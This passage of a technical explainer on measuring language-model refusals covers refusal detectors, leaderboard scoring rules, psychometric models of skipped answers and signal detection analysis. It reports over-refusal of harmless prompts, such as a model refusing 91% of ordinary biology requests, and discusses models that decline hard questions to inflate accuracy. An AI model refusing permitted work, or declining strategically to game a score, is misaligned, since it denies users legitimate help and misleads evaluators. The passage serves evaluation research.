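Suppose a filter missed the same proportion of refusals, 22%, in the second run of the invented example. The tester would count 78 refusals instead of 100, and count the other 22 as wrong attempts. Accuracy on attempts would then appear to be 237 out of 322, or 73.6%, instead of 79%, only because of how the filter handled an apostrophe.

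Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of using a fixed list. Von Recum and colleagues used artificial refusals to train a version of BERT (a small language model) and a simple statistical model that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They compared both classifiers, and several larger models acting as judges, with the majority label from the four people. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge and checked it against 100 replies that two of the researchers had labelled.

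| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter, Kashif and colleagues | Spot refusals | 63 of 67 matches correct; 20 of 91 refusals missed before a correction |
| BERT classifier, von Recum and colleagues | Name the reason | 37.0% correct |
| Classifier using embeddings, von Recum and colleagues | Name the reason | 52.5% correct |
| Best judge (Mistral Large), von Recum and colleagues | Name the reason | 52.1% correct |
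| GPT-5.5 as judge, Li and colleagues | Decide whether the reply complied fully, partly or not at all | 95% correct |
| GPT-5.5 as judge, Li and colleagues | Name the reason | 93.5% correct |

The classifiers in the 2024 study had to name the reason for a known refusal, so their low scores do not mean that they missed half of all refusals. Random guessing would have been right about 6% to 8% of the time. The judge in the 2026 study had only four reasons to choose from, and the two people who set the correct labels had agreed on every label. In the 2024 study, people agreed only moderately, so a program had little chance of matching their majority label much more often than they agreed with each other.

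The 95% figure needs a baseline too. In the same 100 replies, 77 did not comply, so a program that always chose that label would score 77%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.857 on compliance, which is still high. It was less reliable on finer points, such as whether a refusal gave the user a useful alternative (kappa 0.605).

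The choice of method may depend on price. Von Recum and colleagues estimated that 1,000 labels cost about half a cent with the embedding classifier and $10 with GPT-4o. That difference is trivial for 400 questions but not for a service with millions of replies.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a judge mislabelled 5% of the unmarked replies in the invented example, marking five refusals as wrong attempts and three wrong attempts as refusals. It would count 98 refusals instead of 100, so the attempt rate would hardly change. The phrase filter was much more harmful because all its misses went the same way. Kaplan's finding that a judge adds little random noise is therefore only partly reassuring.

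A judge model can also refuse to label a reply. GPT-5.5 declined to label 0.5% of the replies to harmful requests, and Von Recum and colleagues could not assess OpenAI's o1 because it refused to classify refusals so often. Dropping the unlabelled replies will bias the results if they are the most alarming ones.

### Labelling tools that go out of date

A refusal detector that worked well on last year's model may fail on this year's, because the way models refuse also changes. Li and colleagues found an apology in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024. By early 2026, the figure was between 0% and 4%. A filter that searched for "sorry" would have caught most refusals by the older models and almost none by the newer ones. The newer models would have appeared far more willing to answer and, because the missed refusals would count as errors, less accurate.

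A classifier that takes the model's own embeddings as input can also become unreliable when an update changes them, because it was trained on the old ones. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. The classifier's ROC AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. A tester who monitored only confidence might have missed the failure.

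The experiment used simulated noise, and the researchers caution that real updates may behave differently. The noise that made the classifier fail was also large. At a setting of 0.028, random noise in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 84% of the embedding's length. The result shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but leaves open whether a routine update would break one.

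The embedding-based classifier built by von Recum and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes its embeddings from a separate model with published parameters, which the tester can keep unchanged. The classifier can still fail if new refusals are worded differently from its training examples. A judge accessed through an API faces both risks, since its provider may update it while the tested model is also changing.

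The remedy is to check the tool by hand on replies from every new version. Checking only the replies it marked as refusals would not reveal the refusals it missed. Those can only be among the replies it marked as wrong attempts, because a right answer proves that the model tried. The invented example has 63 wrong attempts after the change, few enough to read in full. In a larger evaluation, the tester can read a random 100. If none is a refusal, missed refusals probably make up less than 3% of all the replies marked as wrong attempts.

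### What happens when an evaluation drops refusals

An evaluation that discards refusals can give a misleading result even if every response is labelled correctly. Kashif and colleagues studied this problem in tests for bias, where researchers often remove refusals before scoring because there seems to be nothing to score. Their prompts concerned Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One dataset contained questions about how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other contained questions about what should be done in cases involving housing, work or care.

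Three small open models answered the prompts, and only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. On the first dataset, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Excluding refusals from the results also excluded this difference between the two nationalities.

Putting the refusals back did not help. The researchers ran all the replies through seven scoring tools, including word lists and model judges. On the first dataset, with refusals excluded, a word list called Bias-Lexicon had rated replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95 and lowered the ratio from a Llama judge from 2.38 to 2.03. These tools scored a polite refusal as an unbiased reply, so the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better.

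Another word list, HurtLex, did show a larger gap when the refusals were included, but only because it contained the word "can" and the program split "can't" into "can" and "t". The increase disappeared when "can" was removed from the list.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group beside the bias score for the answered prompts. They also suggest a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. The evidence about Llama comes from one small model, and the prompts about North Koreans may have triggered rules about sanctions instead of a bias against a nationality. Whatever the cause, a tool that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that a model refuses prompts about one group more often than prompts about another.

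A tester who dropped refusals from the invented example would make the same mistake. Accuracy would appear to fall from 80% to 79%, and the report would omit the 80 additional refusals.

### Refusal rates and leaderboards

A refusal rate alone can mislead too, because some requests deserve a refusal. *RefusalBench* tests this with biology research prompts. Its 141 prompts come in sets of three that keep the form of the task the same and vary only the risk: harmless, borderline or dual-use, meaning that the work could serve both research and weapons. A further 15 prompts are so clearly dangerous that every model should refuse them. The benchmark subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on those that a model should refuse. This difference is called Youden's *J*:

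*J* = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Grok's *J* is therefore at least 0.92, while Kimi's is at most 0.09. Ranking models by how often they refuse would rate Kimi as more cautious than Grok, although Kimi hardly distinguished dangerous work from ordinary biology.

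The same comparison can reveal a harmful update. Claude Opus 4.7 separated the risk levels less well than earlier versions, with a 65% lower *J*, and was no better at recognising dual-use requests. About half the models also gave hedged but useful help with dual-use prompts. Counting only refusals would misclassify those replies as full compliance, which is another reason to keep a separate label for partial answers.

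(An unrelated benchmark has the same name. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, test whether models decline to answer when the documents supplied with a question are flawed. According to their 2025 preprint, the model must either answer or return a code for the type of flaw, and a refusal counts as correct only if the code is right. Codes make labelling easier, but an instruction to use them may itself change how often a model refuses.)

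BioTIER, another biology benchmark, reports two scores instead of a single refusal rate. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one set of prompts that models should decline and another that they should always answer, and gives results for 52 models. The first set includes 149 prompts that a model should refuse from the general public but answer for verified researchers. The correct label for these prompts depends on who is asking, so a tester has to use the same type of account in every run.

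General leaderboards face a simpler choice, since every question on an ordinary knowledge test has a right answer and a refusal earns nothing by itself. They can count refusals as wrong, leave them out, or pass the declined questions to a second model, known as a fallback. If a fallback answered 80% of the declined questions correctly, the three rules would give these scores in the invented example:

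| Scoring rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 76% | 59.25% |
| Refusals are left out | 80% | 79% |
| A fallback model answers | 80% | 79.25% |

The last two rules hide most of the change. Leaving refusals out measures the model only on the questions it attempted. Using a fallback measures the combined service, which may be what a customer buys, but some of the right answers come from another model. Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 with and without a fallback show how much results can differ between rules in practice. If a leaderboard changes its rule between two dates, a model's score can rise or fall sharply even if its replies stay the same.

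## Estimating capability when some tasks are declined

The score on a fixed set of questions is the product of two rates:

score = attempt rate × accuracy on attempts

In the invented example, both rates fell:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 380/400 = 95% | 300/400 = 75% | −20 points |
| Accuracy on attempts | 304/380 = 80% | 237/300 = 79% | −1 point |
| Score | 76% | 59.25% | −16.75 points |

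To divide the fall between the two rates, the tester multiplies the change in each rate by the average of the other rate over the two runs:

(−0.20 × 0.795) + (−0.01 × 0.85) = −0.159 − 0.0085 = −0.1675

Fewer attempts therefore account for 15.9 of the 16.75 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.85. These figures use averages of the two runs as weights. Attempts would account for 16.0 points if weighted by the first run's accuracy, and 15.8 if weighted by the second's.

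Accuracy on attempts doesn't measure capability across all 400 questions, because it covers only those the model answered, and that set was different each time. The model looks almost as capable as before and more likely to decline, but this measure can't confirm that.

### The range of possible capability

Before the change, the model declined 20 of the 400 questions. If it had answered them, its accuracy on the full set would have been between 76% (304 out of 400, if all 20 answers were wrong) and 81% (324 out of 400, if all 20 were right). After the change, it declined 100 questions, and the same calculation gives a range of 59.25% to 84.25%.

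The model could have lost as much as 21.75 points, by falling from the top of the first range to the bottom of the second, or gained as much as 8.25 points, by rising from 76% to 84.25%. The replies are compatible with any change in between, and allowing for chance would widen the range further.

Every scoring rule corresponds to a point in these ranges. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that the model could not have answered any of the declined questions, while leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. Either assumption can be wrong. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models declined questions they answered under other conditions, so a refusal does not necessarily mean the model would get the question wrong.

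### When a model declines what it finds hard

A model that declines hard questions becomes more accurate on the questions it answers, even if it has learned nothing new. Similarly, a student who answers only the easy half of an exam may get nearly all of that half right.

In the example, accuracy on attempts barely changed, which could have happened in two ways. The model may have kept its ability and declined 80 more questions regardless of difficulty. Or it may have lost ability and started declining the questions it could no longer answer, which kept its accuracy on the others near 80%. If it had kept its ability and declined mainly hard questions, its accuracy on attempts should have risen.

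The link between refusal and difficulty seems to vary. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared a condition in which models had to answer every question with several in which they could abstain. Before answering, the models rated the effort and ability each question would need, and these ratings helped predict how well they would do. But the models made poor use of the ratings when deciding whether to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer, found that the link between declining well and answering correctly varied across datasets. A tester therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether the question was hard.

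### Comparing the same questions

Pairing the two replies to each question gives these counts:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 214 | 22 | 68 | 304 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 39 | 17 | 76 |
| Declined before | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Total after | 237 | 63 | 100 | 400 |

The model attempted the same 295 questions before and after the change, and got 236 right before and 234 after. Because the questions are identical, a change in their difficulty cannot explain the result. The model lost 22 right answers and gained 20, not many more changes than in the null test, where the unchanged model lost 22 and gained 18.

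McNemar's test is the standard check for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If *b* changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For accuracy on the 295 questions, the statistic is (22 − 20)²/42, or about 0.1. For the decision to attempt, the model newly declined 85 questions and newly attempted 5, which gives (85 − 5)²/90, or about 71. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* also uses McNemar's test to compare how often a model abstains on matched questions.

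The model's willingness to answer has therefore clearly changed, but a statistic of 0.1 doesn't establish that its accuracy stayed the same. Measured accuracy on the 295 questions fell by 0.7 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the data are still compatible with a loss of 5 points.

It helps to report both new refusals and new attempts, because a net rise of 80 refusals could come from 80 new refusals and no new attempts, or from 100 new refusals and 20 new attempts. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports how often a model switches from answering to refusing, and from refusing to answering, when its instructions change on questions that an image cannot answer.

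The pairs also show which questions the model stopped answering. Of the 85 it newly declined, it had got 68 right before, or 80%, exactly its rate on the questions it continued to attempt. The new refusals did not concentrate on questions that the old version found hard. (If the tester had no earlier run, results from other models could serve as a rough guide to difficulty, as they did when Okonkwo and colleagues examined Fable 5's refusals.)

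None of this narrows the range from −21.75 to +8.25 points, which is 30 points wide, or 120 questions. The 85 newly declined questions contribute 85, because the model's new answer to each could have been right or wrong. The 5 newly attempted questions contribute 5. The 15 that the model declined both times contribute 30, because the tester knows neither the old result nor the new one.

To narrow it, the tester has to assume that something about the old version still holds for the new one. If the model would have done about as well on the newly declined questions as before, its capability has hardly changed. But the update might have made the model worse at chemistry and also taught it to decline chemistry questions. The 68 earlier right answers would then reflect an ability the model no longer has, and the table would look the same in both cases.

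The tester can calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be for capability to have fallen by 18 questions, the smallest drop that the test could reliably detect. If nothing changed on the 20 questions declined in the first run, the model would now have to get only 52 of the 85 right instead of 68. Its accuracy on them would have to drop from 80% to 61% while its accuracy on the other 295 questions stayed almost the same. That is possible, but it would require the damage and the refusals to fall largely on the same questions.

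### Omitted answers in educational tests

Examiners have dealt with unanswered questions for decades. They start by asking why an answer is missing. Let *R* record which questions a person answered, and let *Y* be the person's results on the whole test, made up of the observed results *Y*obs and the missing ones *Y*mis. Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, set out the usual three cases:

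- Missing completely at random: *P*(*R* | *Y*) = *P*(*R*). Whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with any result. A fault that blocks one request in ten by chance would do this.
- Missing at random: *P*(*R* | *Y*) = *P*(*R* | *Y*obs). The gaps may depend on results that the examiner can see, but once those are known, they don't depend on the missing ones.
- Not missing at random: the gaps depend on the missing results even after the examiner has taken the observed ones into account. A person who skips questions because they would get them wrong produces gaps of this kind.

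Answers can also be missing at random given other things the tester can observe, such as a question's subject. If a filter blocked half of the biology questions regardless of difficulty, the tester could estimate accuracy on biology from the other half, but if it blocked all of them, the tester would have no biology answers to base an estimate on.

Dropping people with missing answers can be misleading, as Guo and Xu's data show. They used the responses of 493 students in the Dominican Republic to 17 science questions from PISA 2015, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Only 173 students had complete results. When Guo and Xu analysed those students alone, 16 of the 17 questions appeared easier than in an analysis that modelled the missing answers.

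### One trait for ability and another for answering

Item response theory describes a test result as the meeting of a person and a question. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that person *p* gets question *i* right is

*P*(right) = Ψ(*a*ᵢ(θₚ − *b*ᵢ)), where Ψ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people. Ability is a latent trait, meaning that the examiner can't observe it directly and infers it from the pattern of answers.

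Frederic Lord, a psychometrician, suggested in 1983 that omitted answers call for another trait, a person's tendency to respond. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, gives a widely used version:

*P*(answers) = Ψ(ξₚ − βᵢ)

The trait ξ is the person's tendency to answer, and β is how much question *i* discourages answers. The correlation between θ and ξ, which the model estimates from the data, was about 0.4 in Guo and Xu's sample, so more able students tended to leave fewer questions unanswered.

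This version assumes that two students with the same ability and the same tendency to answer are equally likely to skip a question, even if one of them knows the answer and the other does not. Statisticians call this latent ignorability. The Mislevy-Wu model drops the assumption:

*P*(answers) = Ψ(ξₚ − βᵢ − δᵢ*X*)

*X* is 1 if the person would get the question right and 0 otherwise. When δ is zero, the equation reduces to the previous one. When δ is strongly negative, people almost always answer what they know, so someone who skips a question would almost certainly have got it wrong. Counting omissions as wrong and treating them as ignorable are special cases of the same model, and an examiner with enough data can compare them.

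Robitzsch compared models of missing answers using the PISA 2018 mathematics results of 167,092 students in 45 countries, who left 8.4% of answers missing on average. The Mislevy-Wu model fitted best in 44 countries. In 35 countries, even scoring omissions as wrong fitted better than the model with latent ignorability, which many psychometricians had recommended. The median δ was −2.61 for questions that required a written answer and −0.48 for multiple-choice questions. This means that, among students with the same tendency to answer, the odds of writing an answer were about 14 times as high for those who would get it right as for those who would not. For multiple-choice questions, where anyone can guess, the odds of answering were only 1.6 times as high.

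Ireland ranked anywhere from 15th to 23rd depending on the rule for handling skipped questions. In a simulation in which students skipped only questions they would have got wrong, with 10% of answers missing, leaving out the skipped questions overstated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations. When skipping depended only on the two traits, counting skipped questions as wrong understated average ability by 0.14 standard deviations.

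Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, let ability affect the decision to answer directly:

*P*(answers) = Ψ(γ₁ᵢθₚ + γ₂ᵢξₚ − βᵢ)

They applied this to an entrance test that 1,217 students took at an Italian university, where a wrong answer scored lower than a blank. Students left 38.5% of the mathematics questions blank, but only 8.9% of the verbal comprehension questions. Ability clearly affected the decision to answer on 14 of the 36 questions, 10 of them in mathematics. The separate tendency to answer affected that decision on 32. So even within one exam, a blank gave information about ability on some questions but not on others.

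Robitzsch also objects that if examiners ignore omissions, a country can raise its result by telling students to skip what they don't know. No statistical fit can settle this objection. A developer could similarly raise a model's score on a benchmark that leaves out refusals by training the model to decline hard questions.

### Applying the student figures to the example

The δ in the Mislevy-Wu model gives the tester a way to move between the extremes. Let *k* be how many times higher the odds of an attempt are when the model would be right than when it would be wrong. If *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest possible accuracy on the full set, and all questions are alike, the estimate is

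capability = (*U* + *cL*) / (1 + *c*), where *c* = *k* × wrong attempts / right attempts

A larger *k* pulls the estimate towards the lower limit. With *k* the same in both runs, the example gives:

| Assumed *k* | Capability before | Capability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (more likely to decline what it knows) | 80% | 81% | +1 point |
| 1 (refusals unrelated to success) | 80% | 79% | −1 point |
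| 1.6 (students, multiple choice) | 80% | 77% | −3 points |
| 14 (students, written answers) | 77% | 65% | −12 points |
| Unlimited (declines only what it would get wrong) | 76% | 59% | −17 points |

The student values are only illustrations, since nothing suggests that they apply to language models. A value below 1 would be odd for a student, but a model would have one if it was better at biology than at other subjects and a safety filter blocked biology questions.

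The estimate may also depend on why the model declined. In the second run, the model claimed inability 20 times and declined 80 questions in other ways. If every such claim was true in both runs, and the model would have done as well on the other declined questions as on those it attempted, its capability fell from 79% to about 75%. However, the evidence on stated reasons gives little ground for taking the model's claims at face value.

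### Where the models fail for a single language model

The two-trait models rely on differences between people. If many weak students skip a question that many strong ones answer, an examiner can infer something about both the question and the students. Testing one language model provides no such comparison. A low score could mean low ability or hard questions, because the equation for a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) present a framework that guarantees even the correct ranking of abilities and questions only if ability differs across the models tested. They fitted it to 140 models on one benchmark and 2,211 on six others.

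The tester's two runs provide 800 replies, but a two-parameter model with a separate β for each question would have 1,200 unknown question parameters. Asking each question many times gives a more precise success rate but does not separate ability from difficulty.

Changes in ability and in the tendency to answer are easier to estimate than their levels. If the tester assumes latent ignorability, sets every *a* to 1 and keeps the question parameters fixed between runs, the difficulties cancel out of the comparison. The estimated change in ability is then ln(20/22), or −0.1, and the estimated change in the tendency to answer is ln(5/85), or −2.8. These figures restate the paired counts on the statistical model's scale. The tester cannot use them to check whether the new refusals hide a loss of ability, because assuming latent ignorability already rules that out.

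Without that assumption, the original difficulty returns. Matei and Ranalli (2018), in *Dealing with non-ignorable nonresponse in survey sampling*, explain that one usually cannot estimate how the decision to answer depends on the answer, because only respondents' answers are available. Robitzsch could estimate δ because thousands of students answered overlapping sets of questions, and even then the estimate relied on the statistical model having the right form.

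Matei and Ranalli list three further assumptions of the usual single-trait model of responding, and each is doubtful here:

- Conditional independence means that, once the tendency to answer is known, one refusal does not help to predict another. A filter that reacts to a subject will tend to block many questions on that subject together.
- Monotonicity means that a greater tendency to answer never makes an answer to any question less likely. An update could loosen a model's rules on medicine and tighten them on chemistry.
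- Unidimensionality means that one trait explains all the willingness to answer. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the conditions in which models failed to respond seemed to depend more on the study than on the family of models, which suggests that no single tendency carries over from task to task.

The models also build in a student's reasons for leaving a gap. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, criticise the standard two-trait approach for treating the decision to skip as independent of which answer a person would choose. They follow Lord in assuming that people omit an answer when they don't know it and prefer not to guess:

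*P*(omits) = *P*(does not know | θ) × *P*(would rather omit than guess | ξ)

Their statistical model fitted an international test of advanced mathematics and physics better than the alternatives, and its ability estimates agreed slightly better with students' results on written questions. The equation might suit some cases where a language model gives inability as its reason for declining, but not refusals on safety grounds, because the language model may be able to answer correctly.

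### Applications to language models

No published study seems to have modelled language models' refusals using separate traits for ability and willingness to answer. Qu and colleagues leave missing answers out of their calculation and vary the amount and pattern of missing answers only in simulations.

The nearest attempt measures political leaning instead of ability. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues collected responses to 105 political statements from two standard models and four they had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative. They first estimated how likely a model was to avoid a statement, then estimated the leaning of the replies that took a position. They concluded that standard models often avoid political questions rather than show a bias.

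Both stages use the same latent score, ideological bias, so the method has no independent trait for willingness to answer. The researchers reached a sample size of 630 by collecting 105 responses to each statement from each of six models. These repeated measurements contain much less information about how models differ than 630 separate respondents would provide.

Simpler checks are more common. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals and unreadable replies from its main analysis. It then repeats the analysis with each excluded reply replaced by the most common response to that question. If both analyses reach the same conclusion, it does not depend on which of the two treatments is used, though both may be wrong in the same direction.

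For the 400 questions, the tester would learn more from getting the missing answers than from better modelling of why they are missing. If the tester could get the current model to attempt all 100 questions it declined, perhaps by asking them in another form, the range of possible change would shrink from 30 points to 5. The remaining 5 points would come from the 20 questions the old version declined, which the tester could resolve only if that version were still available.

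## Telling a lower refusal threshold from poorer judgement

A model that refuses more often may have a lower threshold for refusing, or it may have become worse at telling which requests it should refuse. The 400 questions in the invented example cannot show which, because a model should answer all of them. The tester also needs a set of requests that the model should refuse. If the model now refuses more of those too, it may just have become more cautious. If it doesn't, its judgement about what to refuse has probably got worse.

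Psychologists face the same problem with eyewitnesses. Witnesses may identify more culprits because they remember better or because they are more willing to pick someone. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate the two, by also counting how often witnesses pick an innocent person.

### Hits and false alarms

For refusals, the hit rate *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that the amounts of evidence from safe and unsafe requests form two overlapping bell curves.

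Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Let *z* convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. If both curves have the same width, then

*z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*FA*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*

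Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d′*, and adding them gives *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A *d′* of zero means that the model refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

Suppose a tester sends 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests before and after an update. Two different changes could raise the overall refusal rate from 50% to 61%:

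| | Before | After: lower threshold | After: mostly poorer judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| Safe requests refused | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| All requests refused | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| *d′* | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.60 | −0.36 |

In the middle column, the model refuses more of both safe and unsafe requests while *d′* stays the same, so only the threshold has moved. A developer could undo this by making the model less cautious. In the last column, the model refuses more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones, so changing the threshold alone would not restore the old performance.

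With 100 requests of each kind, the fall in *c* in the middle column is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95% interval for the change in *d′* runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the model's judgement could still have become noticeably worse.

The formulas break down if the model refuses every unsafe request or no safe ones, because *z*(100%) and *z*(0%) are infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total:

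*H* = (hits + 0.5) / (unsafe requests + 1)

*FA* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (safe requests + 1)

The corrected *d′* depends on the size of the test. A model that made no mistakes would get 3.57 on a test with 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, but 6.02 on one with 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

### System prompts mostly move the threshold

A provider can change how a model responds without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how such edits affect refusals. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. Each kind had three levels of detail. A vague prompt might only tell the model to put safety first,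 an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the most detailed also explained what to do in doubtful cases. Three wordings of each made 72 prompts in total.

They sent the same requests to 13 models under every prompt and calculated *d′* and *c* each time. The table gives the size of each effect as partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

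| Factor | Effect on *c* | Effect on *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Level of detail | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

The average *c* was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Prompts that gave more detail about when to refuse also lowered *c*, from 0.506 to 0.363, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The added detail therefore made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

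*SSP-Bench* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In its tests, harmful requests shared many surface features with harmless ones about dangerous subjects, and models did not consistently distinguish them. An instruction that makes a model warier of harmful requests may therefore also make it warier of these harmless ones.

The evidence is much weaker for the strongest models. Ten of the 13 were open-weight models that answered 850 requests under each prompt. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe. Gupta and Tanwisuth also left out empty replies that a provider's filter had blocked, which a user would experience as refusals. The main result does not depend on these three models, since the kind of prompt also affected *c* much more than *d′* among the other ten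 (0.360 against 0.063). But the three models' *d′* values, from 2.88 for Claude to 4.08 for Gemini, are not comparable with those of models tested on the full set.

In a monitored API, a more cautious system prompt would tend to lower *c* and leave *d′* steady. A large fall in *d′* would be harder to attribute to the prompt, because *d′* differed far more between models than between prompts.

### Reluctance to act in 44 open models

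Most refusal tests label each request only as safe or unsafe. The value of *c* then depends on which requests the test contains, so values from two tests are not comparable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tried to solve this with a test called FLIPACT, in which a rule calculates the strength of the evidence for each question. The questions are about acting rather than refusing. Each one describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise.

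The state of the object is a whole number *v*, with zero as the goal. A tool moves the state up or down by one to three steps. If δ is the direction and μ the number of steps, the evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the state to the goal:

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + δμ|

The right answer is Yes when Δ*U* is above zero. Here is one set of four questions:

| | Humidifier (adds 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
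|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (*v* = −2) | Yes, Δ*U* = +2 | No, Δ*U* = −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (*v* = +3) | No, Δ*U* = −2 | Yes, Δ*U* = +3 |

A model needs the same knowledge of the tools for both rooms, so it cannot do well on all four questions unless it also takes account of the state of the room. Language models labelled what each tool does, and the rule calculated the answers to all 1,880 questions. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

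*P*(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(Δ*U* − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, which corresponds to *d′*. The criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the fitted chance of a Yes reaches one half. A positive τ means that the model is more reluctant to act than the rule. (The sign is the reverse of the one for refusals, where a *low* criterion means caution, because the response being counted here is acting.)

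The researchers tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They could locate the criterion well for 21 of the models they ran without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of those were conservative. The median model approved 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the criterion.

Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B show how far the criterion can move between versions. Release 2501 had a criterion of +2.18 and release 2506 had −1.10, although their accuracy was almost the same, at 61% and 64%. The other published scores imply that the earlier release approved about 44% of helpful actions and 22% of the rest, while the later one approved about 76% and 48%. Those figures give *d′* values of roughly 0.6 and 0.8, so most of the difference was in willingness to act. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*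 (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within model families than across them, but the Mistral releases suggest that a tester should still measure each new version.

Dong and colleagues interpret only the sign and rank of τ, because its exact values should be treated with caution. Models responded more to whether an action would help than to how much it would help, so their answers formed a step instead of a smooth curve. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached one half at any level of evidence, so τ is an extrapolation for those models. τ also behaves like *c* divided by *d′*, so better judgement alone would move it towards zero.

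τ also does not measure general caution. Across 18 models, it barely correlated with the models' criterion on three of four other tests of when to act. The correlation on the fourth test was due entirely to three models.

### Caution or a preference for "No"

A model might score as conservative on FLIPACT because it tends to answer No to any question. To check this, Dong and colleagues reversed the wording for 16 models. They asked, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake rather than whether it was wise, so that No now meant "go ahead". A cautious model should switch to answering Yes, while a model that merely prefers the word No will keep using it and appear reckless.

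Let τ*d* be the model's real threshold and *b* its preference for No. The preference raises the measured criterion under the usual wording and lowers it under the reversed one:

τ(usual) = τ*d* + *b* and τ(reversed) = τ*d* − *b*

The average of the two measurements is therefore the threshold, and half the difference between them is the preference. Four of the models show the contrast:

| Model | τ, usual wording | τ, reversed wordings | Threshold τ*d* | Preference for No, *b* |
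|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
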